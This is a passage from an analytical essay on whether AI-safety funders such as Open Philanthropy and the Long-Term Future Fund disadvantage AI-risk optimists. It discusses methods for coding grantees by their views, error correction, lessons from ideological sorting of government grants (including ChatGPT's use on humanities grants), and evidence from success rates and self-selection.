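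David Thorstad, a philosopher, objected to the choice of judges before the contest closed. He wrote that foundations offering scientific prizes normally put one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with outside experts. The organiser answered that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and that an outsider could not easily represent the funder's point of view. He admitted that he expected most entries to come from people who already shared the staff's basic outlook, and that he feared the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who wrote and argued in an unfamiliar style. Using in-house judges made sense for finding out what would persuade the funder, but it makes the contest weaker evidence that outsiders got a fair hearing.

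Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave FRI $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". This award was separate from the six contest prizes, but it is easy to mistake for the top prize because it was larger than any of them. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists all six prizes in one entry, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, dated August 2023, and the FRI award on its own page.

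### The claim of "hundreds"

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), made the broadest statement in the funder's defence in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that hundreds of the people Open Philanthropy had paid "disagree with us in a major way" about the basic assumptions behind its work on global catastrophic risks, and that some of them disagree about whether AI poses risks on that scale at all. He linked to one example and gave no list.

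The number is plausible. Muehlhauser wrote that most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and to basic research rather than to advocacy for particular measures. Scholarships and fellowships reach many people, who can accept them without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Muehlhauser also had access to information that outsiders lack. But he was defending his employer, and he did not explain how the count was made.

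Even if the number is right, it could include very few optimists. Global catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone disagrees with the funder's premises as much as Belrose does, and someone who expects AGI much sooner than the staff do may disagree as much too. Muehlhauser's wording would be accurate if 300 grantees disputed some premise but only five doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. He also didn't say how many people were funded in total, so readers can't convert his figure into a percentage.

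To verify the claim, an auditor would need a list of people rather than grants. For each person, it would give the premise they dispute, a statement of that view from before the award, and the award's date and amount. The list would also have to include people paid through an employer, whom the grants database usually leaves out, and the total number of people funded over the same years. Since many recipients would not want their names published, the funder could show the list to an outside auditor in confidence, or pay for an anonymous survey that asked every grantee how likely a catastrophe is.

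Disagreement with a funder's premises is also different from criticism of its donors. In the same discussion Oliver Habryka, himself a critic, accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it. He guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz in public could cost a grantee money. He gave no example. If he is right, an optimist who accuses Moskovitz of buying public opinion might lose a grant that a quieter optimist with the same view of AI would keep.

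### What single cases can prove

Belrose's grant and Pope's prize disprove the claim that Open Philanthropy never pays optimists. It has also funded a sceptic, Hanson, and his grant is stronger evidence against the claim that it never pays sceptics, because the funder discussed his doubts with him before awarding it.

We can learn almost nothing about success rates from the same cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 optimists apply to a funder that accepts 10% of everyone else. It will fund about 20 of them if it treats them the same way, and about five if it accepts only 2.5% of them. Even at the lower rate, it has a 99% chance of funding at least one optimist and an 88% chance of funding at least three. Three named examples are therefore nearly as likely to turn up if the funder accepts optimists at a quarter of the usual rate as if it treats them fairly. A long list of names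 would be more informative, but only to someone who knew how many optimists had applied.

The way people find cases makes them even weaker evidence. A funder's defenders look for optimists it has funded, and its critics look for optimists it has turned down. Both can find examples whatever the success rates are, so a collection of examples on either side will reflect how hard someone searched.

Prizes are a poor guide to ordinary grants. The contest judges were looking for something close to disagreement with the funder, and they could read the finished essay before awarding any money. An ordinary applicant asks for money in advance and competes with other projects on how much each would reduce the risk. The reviewer has to guess whether the work will succeed, and doubts about the applicant's outlook can affect that guess. Pope's $50,000 prize was also less than a tenth of what the EleutherAI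 grant provides in an average year.

The cases also differ in what the money was for. Open Philanthropy paid Hanson to analyse a scenario and Belrose to study the inside of AI models, and neither grant was for arguing that the danger is small. The contest did pay for such arguments, but only once and after they were written. FRI's $150,000 project examined both sides. None of these payments supported what Hanson and Sempere said was missing, a lasting organisation whose job is to make the optimists' case.

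## Sorting grantees by their views

To find what share of a funder's grantees are optimists, someone has to sort every grantee into a category using a written rule, because individual named cases can't show that share. The rule has to specify who or what gets the label, which of their views count, and as of what date. Reasonable people will choose different rules, and three of Open Philanthropy's entries show how much the result depends on those choices.

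### Organisation, person or project

Open Philanthropy named Nora Belrose only in the description of the EleutherAI grant, not in its title, and the researchers she hires may not share her views. Robin Hanson's grant appears under George Mason University. The AI Worldviews Contest winners are even harder to sort, because Open Philanthropy put all eight into a single entry. The copy of that entry on the website of Open Philanthropy's main donor has a blank organisation field.

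| Entry | Amount | Coded by organisation | Coded by person | Coded by project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Unknown | Optimist (Belrose) | Neutral: tools for looking inside AI models |
| George Mason University | $277,435 | Unknown | Sceptic (Hanson) | Sceptical: AI as ordinary software |
| Contest winners | $225,000 | Blank | One clear optimist (Pope) among eight people | Mixed: six essays |

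Whether an analyst should code the person, the project or the organisation depends on the complaint and the type of grant. If critics say that a funder penalises people for their opinions, the analyst should code the person. If they say that nobody funds work arguing that AI catastrophe is unlikely, the analyst should code the project, and Belrose's grant then no longer counts as money for optimists. Coding the organisation makes most sense for general support, since the organisation decides how to spend it.

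Candid, which processes data on about three million grants a year, gives a grant the recipient's code when the description is too vague to classify, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. That is sensible for subjects, because an unexplained grant to a hospital is probably for health, but it works badly here because a person's opinion about AI can't be inferred from their employer in the same way. Candid's rule that staff may not make assumptions and need evidence in the text for every code is more useful.

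In the same three entries, the optimists' share of people differs greatly from their share of dollars. If the analyst codes by person and counts only Belrose and Pope as optimists, they make up 20% of the ten named people but account for 86% of the money. If the analyst codes Belrose's project as neutral, the optimists' share of the money falls to 1.6%. Within the contest, Pope is 12.5% of the winners, wrote 17% of the essays and received 22% of the money. These entries aren't a fair sample of the funder's grants, but they show that one large grant can determine a dollar total. An analyst should therefore say how they coded the largest grants.

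### Which view, and when

A coder who treated any challenge to the funder's outlook as optimism could count all eight contest winners as optimists instead of one, even though Halperin and his co-authors wrote about when AI would arrive rather than whether people could control it. Opposing a pause in AI research, as Belrose does, doesn't prove optimism either, since someone who thinks the danger is great might oppose a pause for fear that it would backfire. It is safer to record each view in its own column (the probability of catastrophe, the difficulty of alignment, the arrival date and the preferred policy) and to combine them only by a stated rule.

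Sorting grantees by their probability estimates requires a cut-off, so it is less exact than it looks. Counting everyone at 10% or below as an optimist would include Nuño Sempere, Pope and Belrose, but also at least one of Open Philanthropy's own contest judges, since the lowest estimate among the judges was about 5%. An analyst can deal with this by choosing the main cut-off in advance and showing the results for several others.

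The date of a statement matters because a funder can only hold an opinion against an applicant if it knows the opinion when it decides. Belrose's post against a pause came out two months before the listed award date. That would make Belrose an optimist under a rule that accepts anything published before the award, but if the rule requires a statement at least six months old, the coder would need to find an earlier one. Pope received his prize before he and Belrose published their 1% figure, so a coder would have to rely on what he had already written, including the winning essay.

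Classifying grantees by their current views confuses the funder's choices with changes in grantees' views after the grant. Suppose that 10 of 100 grantees were optimists when they received their money and that four of them have since become worried, perhaps after years among worried colleagues. A count of current views would show 6% optimists, and a critic might blame the whole shortage of optimists on the funder's selection. Current views are the right ones to use for measuring how varied the field is today.

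### Grantees who have said nothing

Many grantees have probably never publicly stated a view on AI catastrophe. The easiest method, dropping them and calculating the optimists' share of the rest, gives the correct share for all grantees only if optimists are as likely as other grantees to state their views publicly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has 1,000 grantees and 10% of them are optimists. If 10% of the optimists and 40% of the others have stated a view, the analyst will find 10 optimists among 370 people, or 2.7%. If the two rates are reversed, the analyst will find 40 among 130, or 31%, even though the funder made the same grants.

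I expect counts of optimists among grantees to be too low more often than too high, partly because people who study AI's dangers write about them for a living, while an engineer who finds those dangers far-fetched has little reason to publish an essay saying so. Some optimists may also keep quiet to protect their funding. But optimists stand out in a field where most people are worried, and the funder's defenders have a reason to look for them, which could push the count up.

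Counting silent grantees as worried is no better, since it would put the optimists' share at 1% in the example with 370 speakers. The analyst should instead class silent grantees as "unknown" and give the range of possible answers. In the example, the share is 1% if none of the 630 silent grantees is an optimist and 64% if all of them are. That range is too wide to be useful, but a small confidential survey could narrow it. If the analyst picked 100 of the silent grantees at random, all of them answered and 14 were optimists, the best estimate for the whole list would be 9.8%, very close to the true share. The survey would be less reliable if many of those 100 refused to answer.

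### Correcting for coding mistakes

Even among people who have said something, a coder will miss some optimists and wrongly flag some others. Let *p* be the true share of optimists, *s* the fraction of true optimists whom the coder catches, and *f* the fraction of everyone else whom the coder wrongly calls optimists. The share that the coder reports, *q*, is then:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

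Suppose a coder correctly identifies 60% of the optimists among a funder's grantees and mislabels 5% of the other grantees as optimists. True optimist shares of 5%, 10% and 20% will then appear as 7.75%, 10.5% and 16%. At these error rates, the coder overcounts optimists when their true share is below about 11% and undercounts them when it is above. Coding errors also make funders look more alike than they are. If optimists are 20% of one funder's grantees and 5% of another's, the first share is four times the second, but the coder will report it as only about twice as large.

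The list of names will be less accurate than the reported share of optimists. Among 1,000 grantees of whom 50 are optimists, the coder will correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag about 47. Most people on a published list of "funded optimists" would therefore not be optimists, although the reported share would be less than three percentage points too high.

An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true share by turning the formula round:

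*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a reported share of 7.75%, this gives 0.0275 / 0.55, or 5%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction is sensitive to errors in *f* when optimists are a small share of grantees, because most of the people flagged as optimists are then flagged by mistake. If *f* were actually 3% instead of 5%, the same reported share would mean that 8.3% of grantees were optimists, and if it were 7%, only 1.4% would be. The analyst therefore has to measure the error rates, for instance by coding people who have also answered a confidential survey, and should do so separately for each funder if the kinds of grantee differ.

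### When others sorted grants by ideology

Two recent attempts to sort American government grants show how these mistakes happen. In October 2024 the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that 3,483 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), worth more than $2.05 billion, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas.

The staff started with 32,198 grants and searched their descriptions for 699 words and phrases. They removed grants with no match or only one, which left 25,981. They then used a spreadsheet formula to look for words in combination and again removed single matches, which reduced the list to 6,580. Next they removed grants that used ambiguous words such as "barrier" and "black" in a scientific sense, leaving 3,514. The staff read 1,461 of these individually and removed only 31, about 2%.

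An outside reader found far more mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reports that, of 100 listed grants picked at random, 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. This was one person's judgement, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but the result is hard to reconcile with a 2% error rate unless the staff were using a much broader definition. If 40% is right, the committee's "more than ten percent" of all NSF grants falls to about 4%. The check covered only flagged grants, so it does not show how many the committee missed, and the correction formula needs both kinds of error.

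Most of the false matches came from a sentence or two, often at the end of a technical proposal, about outreach to women or minorities. House Science Committee Democrats, who were attacking the list, pointed out that the law requires the NSF to consider the wider benefits of each project, and that such outreach is one way to meet the requirement. ProPublica found other grants that the staff had apparently listed because of terms with two meanings. "POC" can stand for "people of color", but in a project on detecting infections it meant "point of care". One flood project contained standard text that the NSF, not the researchers, had written during Trump's first term, and the same text appeared in more than two dozen other listed grants.

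Applicants to a safety-aligned funder may explain how their project would reduce the risk of catastrophe even if they think catastrophe is very unlikely, because the funder asks about it. Anyone who classifies grantees by their grant descriptions would then mistake these optimists for worried researchers, so it is better to rely on what grantees have written elsewhere.

Outsiders could not check the Senate labels at first because the committee had not published the list, as Minding the Campus complained in *Division, Extremism, and Ideology at the National Science Foundation*. The Senate Commerce Committee published it in February 2025 with *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*. The blogger then read the 100 grants in one hour.

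The other attempt used a chatbot. In March 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting office, began choosing grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The agency's staff had already rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the cancellations, describes how one of the two employees, Justin Fox, asked ChatGPT about grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI, and he gave ChatGPT only a short description of the grant from a spreadsheet.

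Asking whether something relates "at all" to a subject encourages a yes answer. ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he disagreed with the labels that lawyers later showed him. The labels were also inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT flagged two of the 11 grants for new heating and cooling equipment. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years.

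McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional, and the agency has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected that argument and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", PBS reported. Outsiders know the exact question put to ChatGPT only because the lawsuit forced the government to hand over its files. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has since published depositions from the case.

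An analyst who asked a chatbot whether a grantee expresses any doubt about AI risk would make the same mistake in another field, because nearly everyone has some doubts about the risk, including people who expect the worst.

### Language models as coders

Careful use of language models gives much better results than Fox's. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared a model's labels with human labels on 1,057 Reddit comments, mostly about the war between Israel and Hamas. The model was right 87% of the time with a carefully written prompt and 84% with a simple one, and it used the "undefined" category slightly too often. People openly take sides on that war, whereas many researchers only hint at their views on AI risk.

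Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) ran the nearest test to this problem in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*. They asked whether cognitive scientists who use a certain family of mathematical models believe the brain really works that way or merely find the models useful. The scientists rarely say which outright. Three language models scored 6,858 passages from 210 articles on a seven-step scale. Their overall agreement was good, at about 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but fell to about 0.15 for passages in the middle of the scale. Anyone coding AI researchers' views would face the same difficulty with people who hedge.

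Kucuk and colleagues also found that only 1.4% of the articles stayed within one step of the scale and that nearly 60% covered four or more. One quotation is therefore poor evidence of what a person thinks. An early version of their prompt stated which answer would be most common, which inflated the agreement. An analyst would create the same problem by including in a prompt that most grantees of safety funders are worried. One expert provided the reference labels, so the study can't show whether human experts would have agreed any better.

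In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelling opinions in reports on the war in Ukraine agreed with each other 86% of the time, while each agreed with a model 70% to 73% of the time. But *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither people nor models were reliable enough on evaluative language, and concluded that the instructions must state whether implied attitudes count. For AI risk, that means deciding whether to assign a view to a researcher who jokes about doomsayers but has never argued against them.

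A model's accuracy can also vary with the subject. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a model identified 88% of the documents that took a given position, but 23% of the documents it flagged did not take that position. The share of correct flags ranged from 85% for environmental protection to 69% for law and order. So published figures for another subject can't replace a test on AI researchers.

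Background on a writer helps a model identify the writer's views. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a profile of each author's past posts and found that well-chosen political posts worked better than a larger random selection. An analyst should therefore give the model the grantee's own dated writing about AI risk, rather than the grant entry or everything the person has published.

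Small errors in labels can still overturn a conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) used language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real difference. By trying a few models and rewording the prompt, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Newer models probably do better, but researchers may still be tempted to reword the prompt until they get the result they want. The paper recommends choosing the model and prompt in advance, and found that 100 human labels guarded against false positives better than 100,000 machine labels.

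### A minimum standard

A count of optimists among grantees should meet at least five conditions before anyone relies on it:

- The analyst writes and publishes the rule, including the unit, the date, the view and the cut-off, before coding begins.
- Two people code every grantee without seeing each other's answers, the funder's name or the size of the grant.
- The analyst reports how well the two agreed, using a score that allows for chance.
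- Coders use an "unknown" category, and the results show how large it is.
- The analyst publishes the full file, with the dated public statement behind each label.

The score for agreement between coders has to allow for chance because optimists are probably rare. Two coders who each labelled 5% of grantees as optimists at random would agree more than 90% of the time, since both would call nearly everyone a non-optimist. Cohen's kappa, a common score that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two coders each labelled 5% of grantees as optimists and agreed on 92% of all grantees, their kappa would be only about 0.16.

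Publishing the file puts named people at risk, because it labels them by opinion and somebody could use it to decide whose funding to cut. Using only public statements reduces the risk, and the analyst can report survey answers as totals.

No analysis of AI safety grants by the grantees' views appears to have met this standard. The best-known figures measure other things or can't be checked. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate is a total of donations. The count of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money is grouped by the organisations' topics. Luke Muehlhauser referred to "hundreds" of dissenting grantees but gave no list and no rule for deciding who counted.

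If two coders each spent half an hour on each of the 226 grants in Coefficient Giving's public AI safety entries for 2025, the work would take 226 hours in total, or less than three weeks per coder. Finding the lead researchers behind grants to large institutions would take additional time, which the funder could reduce by naming them.

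## Applications that were refused or never made

An analyst who sorted every grantee correctly would still not know how many optimists had applied, and a formula shows how much that matters. Let *a* be the optimists' share of the applicant pool, *s* their success rate and *r* the success rate of everyone else. Then:

optimists' share of grants = *a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*)

A grant list shows the result but none of the three numbers that determine it. Suppose three funders each receive 1,000 applications and make 200 grants, and the optimists' proposals are as good as anyone else's.

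| Funder | Optimists who apply | Optimists' success rate | Others' success rate | Grants to optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 20% | 20% | 10 of 200 |
| Biased against optimists | 100 | 10% | 21.1% | 10 of 200 |
| Favours optimists | 25 | 40% | 19.5% | 10 of 200 |

All three funders publish the same list of 200 grantees, 10 of whom are optimists. But the funder biased against optimists accepts them at about half the rate of other applicants, and the one that favours them accepts them at about twice the rate.

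If *p* is the optimists' share of grants, the formula can be turned round:

*s* / *r* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

An outsider could therefore compare the success rates, but only by knowing the optimists' share of applicants quite precisely. If a survey showed only that *a* was between 4% and 7%, the list above would fit both a funder that accepted optimists 26% more often than other people and one that accepted them 30% less often. Luck adds more uncertainty, since a random draw of 200 winners from the neutral funder's pool would include between 5 and 15 optimists about 95% of the time.

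### Guessing at refusals from a list of grants

An applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund ran into this problem with project topics rather than opinions. The fund's website welcomed projects on global catastrophic risks other than AI, such as nuclear conflict, but the applicant looked through its recent public grants and found only AI and biosecurity projects among those on such risks. A lack of applications didn't seem to be the reason, because the applicant had proposed projects on other risks and knew several other people who had.

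The fund's head confirmed that it rarely supported anything outside those two areas. He said he would check internally whether the mix of applications was very different from the mix of grants, which even he could not tell without looking at the applications.

The applicant was largely right, but a handful of known refusals could not have shown it. A fund that accepts 20% of proposals on every topic still has a 33% chance of rejecting all five proposals in a given group. The chance is 17% for a group of eight and about 1% for a group of 20.

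The applicant also suggested that the website should warn people off topics with little hope of funding. That would save everyone time, but people who would otherwise have been refused would not apply at all, and the public list of grants would look the same before and after.

The Long-Term Future Fund once described proposals close to its cut-off to show donors what extra money would buy. It published nine fictionalised cases, seven on AI and two on biotechnology, that resembled proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The descriptions cover each applicant's plan and record but not their views on AI risk, and they don't separate the acceptances from the rejections. Because the fund changed the details to protect the applicants, readers can't identify them and look up their views. The cases also leave out every proposal that the fund rejected easily, and a biased funder might reject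 most optimists at that stage.

### Published success rates

The Long-Term Future Fund published overall success rates. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) gave a rate for late 2021. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered the following 16 months, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covered the 11 months after that. A desk rejection is a refusal without a full evaluation, often because the request is unrelated to the fund's purpose.

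| Period | Success rate excluding desk rejections | Success rate including them |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 54% | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% (159 of 672) | 19.3% (159 of 825) |

The fund's acceptance rate more than halved, largely because money became scarce. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, which would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard rose several more times, peaked around September 2023 and then fell. A proposal rejected that September might have been funded 18 months earlier.

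An analyst who ignored these dates could find bias where there was none. Suppose, with invented numbers of applicants, that 80% of optimists applied when the fund accepted 23.7% and 20% applied when it accepted 50%, while other applicants did the reverse. The optimists' overall success rate would be 29% and everyone else's nearly 45%, even though the fund accepted both groups at the same rate in each period. This could easily happen if optimists heard about the fund later than others did.

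Desk rejections can also hide bias. The fund desk-rejected 153 of the 825 applications in the last period. If its managers had quickly dismissed optimists' proposals as off-topic, the rate that excludes desk rejections would not show that bias.

Acceptance rates are also unreliable for comparing funders. One of the managers estimated that the Future Fund, the FTX charity, had accepted about 4% of applications in 2022, although its standard was if anything lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's in 2023. It had attracted different applicants. The manager also said that the Long-Term Future Fund's rough count for 2023 treated withdrawn applications as failures, even though people often withdraw because someone else has funded them.

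None of these rates is broken down by the applicants' views. Someone with access to the applications could work out that breakdown, and many of the applications still exist. According to *Closing the LTFF*, when the fund's managers decided to close it, they passed almost all the applications they had permission to share to a new programme, Lightcone Commons, but the file is private. EA Funds has promised that the successor fund's quarterly reports will break down its grants by cause area and size. If the reports also broke down applications this way, readers could answer the question about neglected risks. A confidential question on the application form about the chance of catastrophe would make it possible to answer the question about optimists.

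### Reasons for refusal

Applicants rarely learn why they were refused. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance warned that most people who submitted the short first form would get no feedback. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the outside guesses he had seen were wrong. His team often turned down work it considered good, because another funder was a better fit or the team had other priorities that quarter.

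A single refusal shows almost nothing about whether a funder is biased against AI optimists, but a thousand refusals could provide evidence if someone sorted them by the applicants' views and could compare them with the acceptances.

Some refusals clearly have nothing to do with applicants' opinions. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped taking proposals for using AI in forecasting, and less than three weeks later it announced that it was winding down the fund responsible. It then told applicants, in its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting, to expect fewer grants than originally announced. Some of the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe are forecasters, so a few optimists may have lost funding this way. If they did, it was because they worked in a field the funder was leaving.

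Legal constraints can also limit which grants a funder will consider. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy were often legally complex for the charity that hosted the fund, and that over time he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider. This would have affected both optimists and pessimists who wanted money for one-person policy projects.

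Grantmakers sometimes fund proposals despite doubting the approach. In Bergal and colleagues' report, Oliver Habryka explained why he had approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher whose direction he had long thought unpromising. Turner's results had shown Habryka to be at least partly wrong, and Habryka thought it more important to reward work that did this than work whose effects he could already predict. The two men disagreed about how to make AI safe, which is very different from disagreeing about whether it is dangerous.

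### People who never apply

A success rate covers only people who applied. Optimists can be scarce among applicants because of selection into applying, meaning the differences between people who apply and people who could have but did not. Suppose 2,000 people could do the work a funder wants, and 200 of them are optimists. If 50 of the optimists and 950 of the others apply, they form the neutral funder's applicant pool in the first table. Optimists are then 10% of the capable people but only 5% of the grantees, even though the funder treated every applicant alike.

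The simplest reason for such a difference, and the one behind Sempere's joke, is that people seldom devote their careers to a problem they think is small. A blogger who is sceptical of AI risk calls this a motivation gap and compares it to the absence of door-to-door atheists, since only believers feel a duty to spread the word. Those who do write against the case for catastrophe often do so out of anger, political loyalty or amusement, so many of their arguments are careless. The blogger reports earning nothing from a long series of sceptical articles.

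One reader objected that money would not make hostile critics careful, because the best work on both sides comes from people who would do it anyway. The reader noted that many of those who worried early about AI risk had worked on it even though this hurt their income and reputation. The objection is fair for existing critics, but it is weaker for people who have never written about AI risk because nobody offered to pay for their time. A funder can reach them by hiring for skill and ignoring opinions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its superforecasters.

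If the motivation gap explains why few optimists apply, they should be fairly common among applicants for work that interests engineers for its own sake, such as tools for looking inside AI models, and rare among applicants for work that matters only if the danger is real. Someone with the application files could check this. If optimists were equally rare in both groups, something else would be keeping them away.

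Better-paid jobs in industry probably draw some of them off. So do the calls for proposals, which decide what an applicant can ask for. The Coefficient Giving call on AI governance named six subjects:

- technical tools for governance
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including how soon and how suddenly powerful AI might arrive

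It was more open to dissent than critics might expect. It predicted that many strong applicants would hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most staff. A project could examine how strong the evidence was for an important claim about the risks, or argue that a proposed policy was unwise.

However, in the call the funder also asked every applicant for a plausible strategy for reducing the chance or severity of a global catastrophe from AI. An optimist could answer that better evidence would help funders stop wasting money, but the request is awkward for someone who thinks the catastrophe won't happen. The funder added that familiarity with the outlook behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's odds, which favours people already in its network.

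Two of its other rules are relevant to Sempere and Hanson's complaint that no organisation exists to argue the other side. General support went to established organisations with a record of relevant success, and a new organisation with several aims was usually out of scope. Both rules are sensible and apply to pessimists too, but in practice they make it harder for optimists to catch up, because the pessimists built their organisations years ago and the optimists have hardly any.

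Some people don't apply because they expect to be refused. The form is a small obstacle, since Coefficient Giving advised spending no more than an hour on it and expected the full proposal to take another two to six hours. Designing a project worth proposing is a larger obstacle. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start something depends partly on how hard it is to try, because most founders have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. An optimist who puts the chance of success at 2% will rationally keep the job, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

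A mistaken expectation of bias can also perpetuate itself. If optimists don't apply because they see few optimists among the grantees, next year's list will have few optimists as well. Publishing success rates by applicants' views on AI would stop this, if the rates were fair.

### Grants that begin without an application

Funders award much of the money without any application to count. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that staff usually find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls. An investigator picks out a promising person or organisation, talks to them and, if still interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree, a fuller investigation follows, typically taking one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Senior staff then decide whether to recommend the grant.

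The organisation reports that it pays more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves. Nearly all the choosing happens before that stage, so the figure does not show how likely a proposal is to be funded. If no investigator thought to call an optimist, that person would not appear among the approvals or the refusals, and even an auditor with every internal file might find no trace of the decision.

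Auditing this kind of grantmaking would require a different denominator. An auditor could list everyone qualified to do a certain type of work, using publications for example, record each person's views, and compare how often investigators had contacted people with different views. The comparison would be rough, because investigators also look for qualities that publications don't reveal.

Funders increasingly seem to look for projects themselves rather than wait for applications. Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves. A job notice, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, advertised for recruiters to help staff "headhunt founders for new projects". Recruiters can approach people who would never have applied, including optimists, but recruiters who rely on recommendations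 from current grantees will mostly meet people who think like those grantees.

An analyst would also need to separate invited from uninvited proposals. According to a directory for applicants, 1% to 2% of unsolicited proposals to Coefficient Giving's science and global health research fund succeed. If AI grants work similarly, and researchers worried about AI are usually invited to apply while optimists usually apply without an invitation, optimists would have a much lower success rate because of how they applied. That would still be a disadvantage, and the remedy would be to change whom the staff invite.

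### The dispute over right-of-center groups

Few people have argued in public about whether optimists fail to apply or funders discourage them, but there was a very similar argument in late 2024 about conservative groups working on AI policy. Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued that good opportunities were scarce and that money was available, perhaps tens of millions of dollars. His team had searched for years and found only a few right-of-center projects that met its standard. He pointed out that most people in AI policy were left of center, as were their contacts, and said this made conservative work especially urgent and neglected.

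Habryka replied that Good Ventures had little interest in funding such groups and that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. He argued that founders could see this and so had a strong reason not to work with the political right. He also thought that earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had kept Muehlhauser from meeting most of the people who could do the work well. He knew of one or two projects that had eventually found funding, and he had the impression that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not thought those projects were good enough, and he asked Habryka to refer capable people to him.

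Another participant took a middle position, arguing that donors may decline work that conflicts with their values. But a donor as important to the field as Good Ventures, they said, should be open about what it won't fund, because people choose careers based on what it will fund.

Habryka and Muehlhauser would both expect few good conservative proposals, so the shortage can't settle which of them is right. Muehlhauser's evidence that there were "few projects above our bar" also depends partly on where his team set that bar, and Habryka named no founder who had given up. A better test became possible in October 2025, when Good Ventures widened the range of right-of-center work it would consider. If Habryka is right, more right-of-center groups should have applied over the following year or two. If Muehlhauser is right, the change should have made little difference. The test is imperfect because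 AI became a much bigger political issue in the same period, which would have brought in new groups anyway. Comparing the growth in conservative applications with the growth in others would partly correct for this.

A funder could in good faith give Muehlhauser's answer about optimists, and a critic could give Habryka's. The optimists' case is harder in one respect, because a conservative who fears AI shares the funder's goal and an optimist may not. Muehlhauser's team also actively sought conservatives. Apart from the essay contest and the forecasting grants, there is little sign that a safety-aligned funder has searched as persistently for optimists.

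### Fear of speaking

Almost all the evidence that fear silences optimists or stops them from applying is testimony, such as from the researchers who would talk to Politico only anonymously. Habryka guessed that publicly attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz could cost a grantee money. He added in the Open Philanthropy discussion that criticising Open Philanthropy itself probably carried a similar but much smaller risk.

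In August 2022, an outsider warned that effective altruists who depended on FTX's money had reason to keep quiet about cryptocurrency, and admitted to using a pseudonym to protect their own reputation. FTX collapsed three months later, which made the warning look wise. But the author had set out to show that the incentive existed and called its actual effects almost secondary. Estimating how many AI optimists stay silent would require evidence of such effects.

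Anonymous testimony can show that some people are afraid but not how many, because frightened people have more reason than others to ask for anonymity, and journalists have more reason to quote them. A reader also can't check whether an anonymous critic ever applied for a grant or had a weak proposal.

Grantees' requests for anonymity are a poor measure of whether AI optimists are afraid to tell funders their views. Zhang and colleagues reported that, of 141 Long-Term Future Fund grantees, 25 asked for anonymity in the fund's public reports and another 13 asked for no public report at all. Zhang suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because having a public funder can be annoying. The requests also concerned what the public would learn about the grants, so they don't show whether anyone hid an opinion from the fund.

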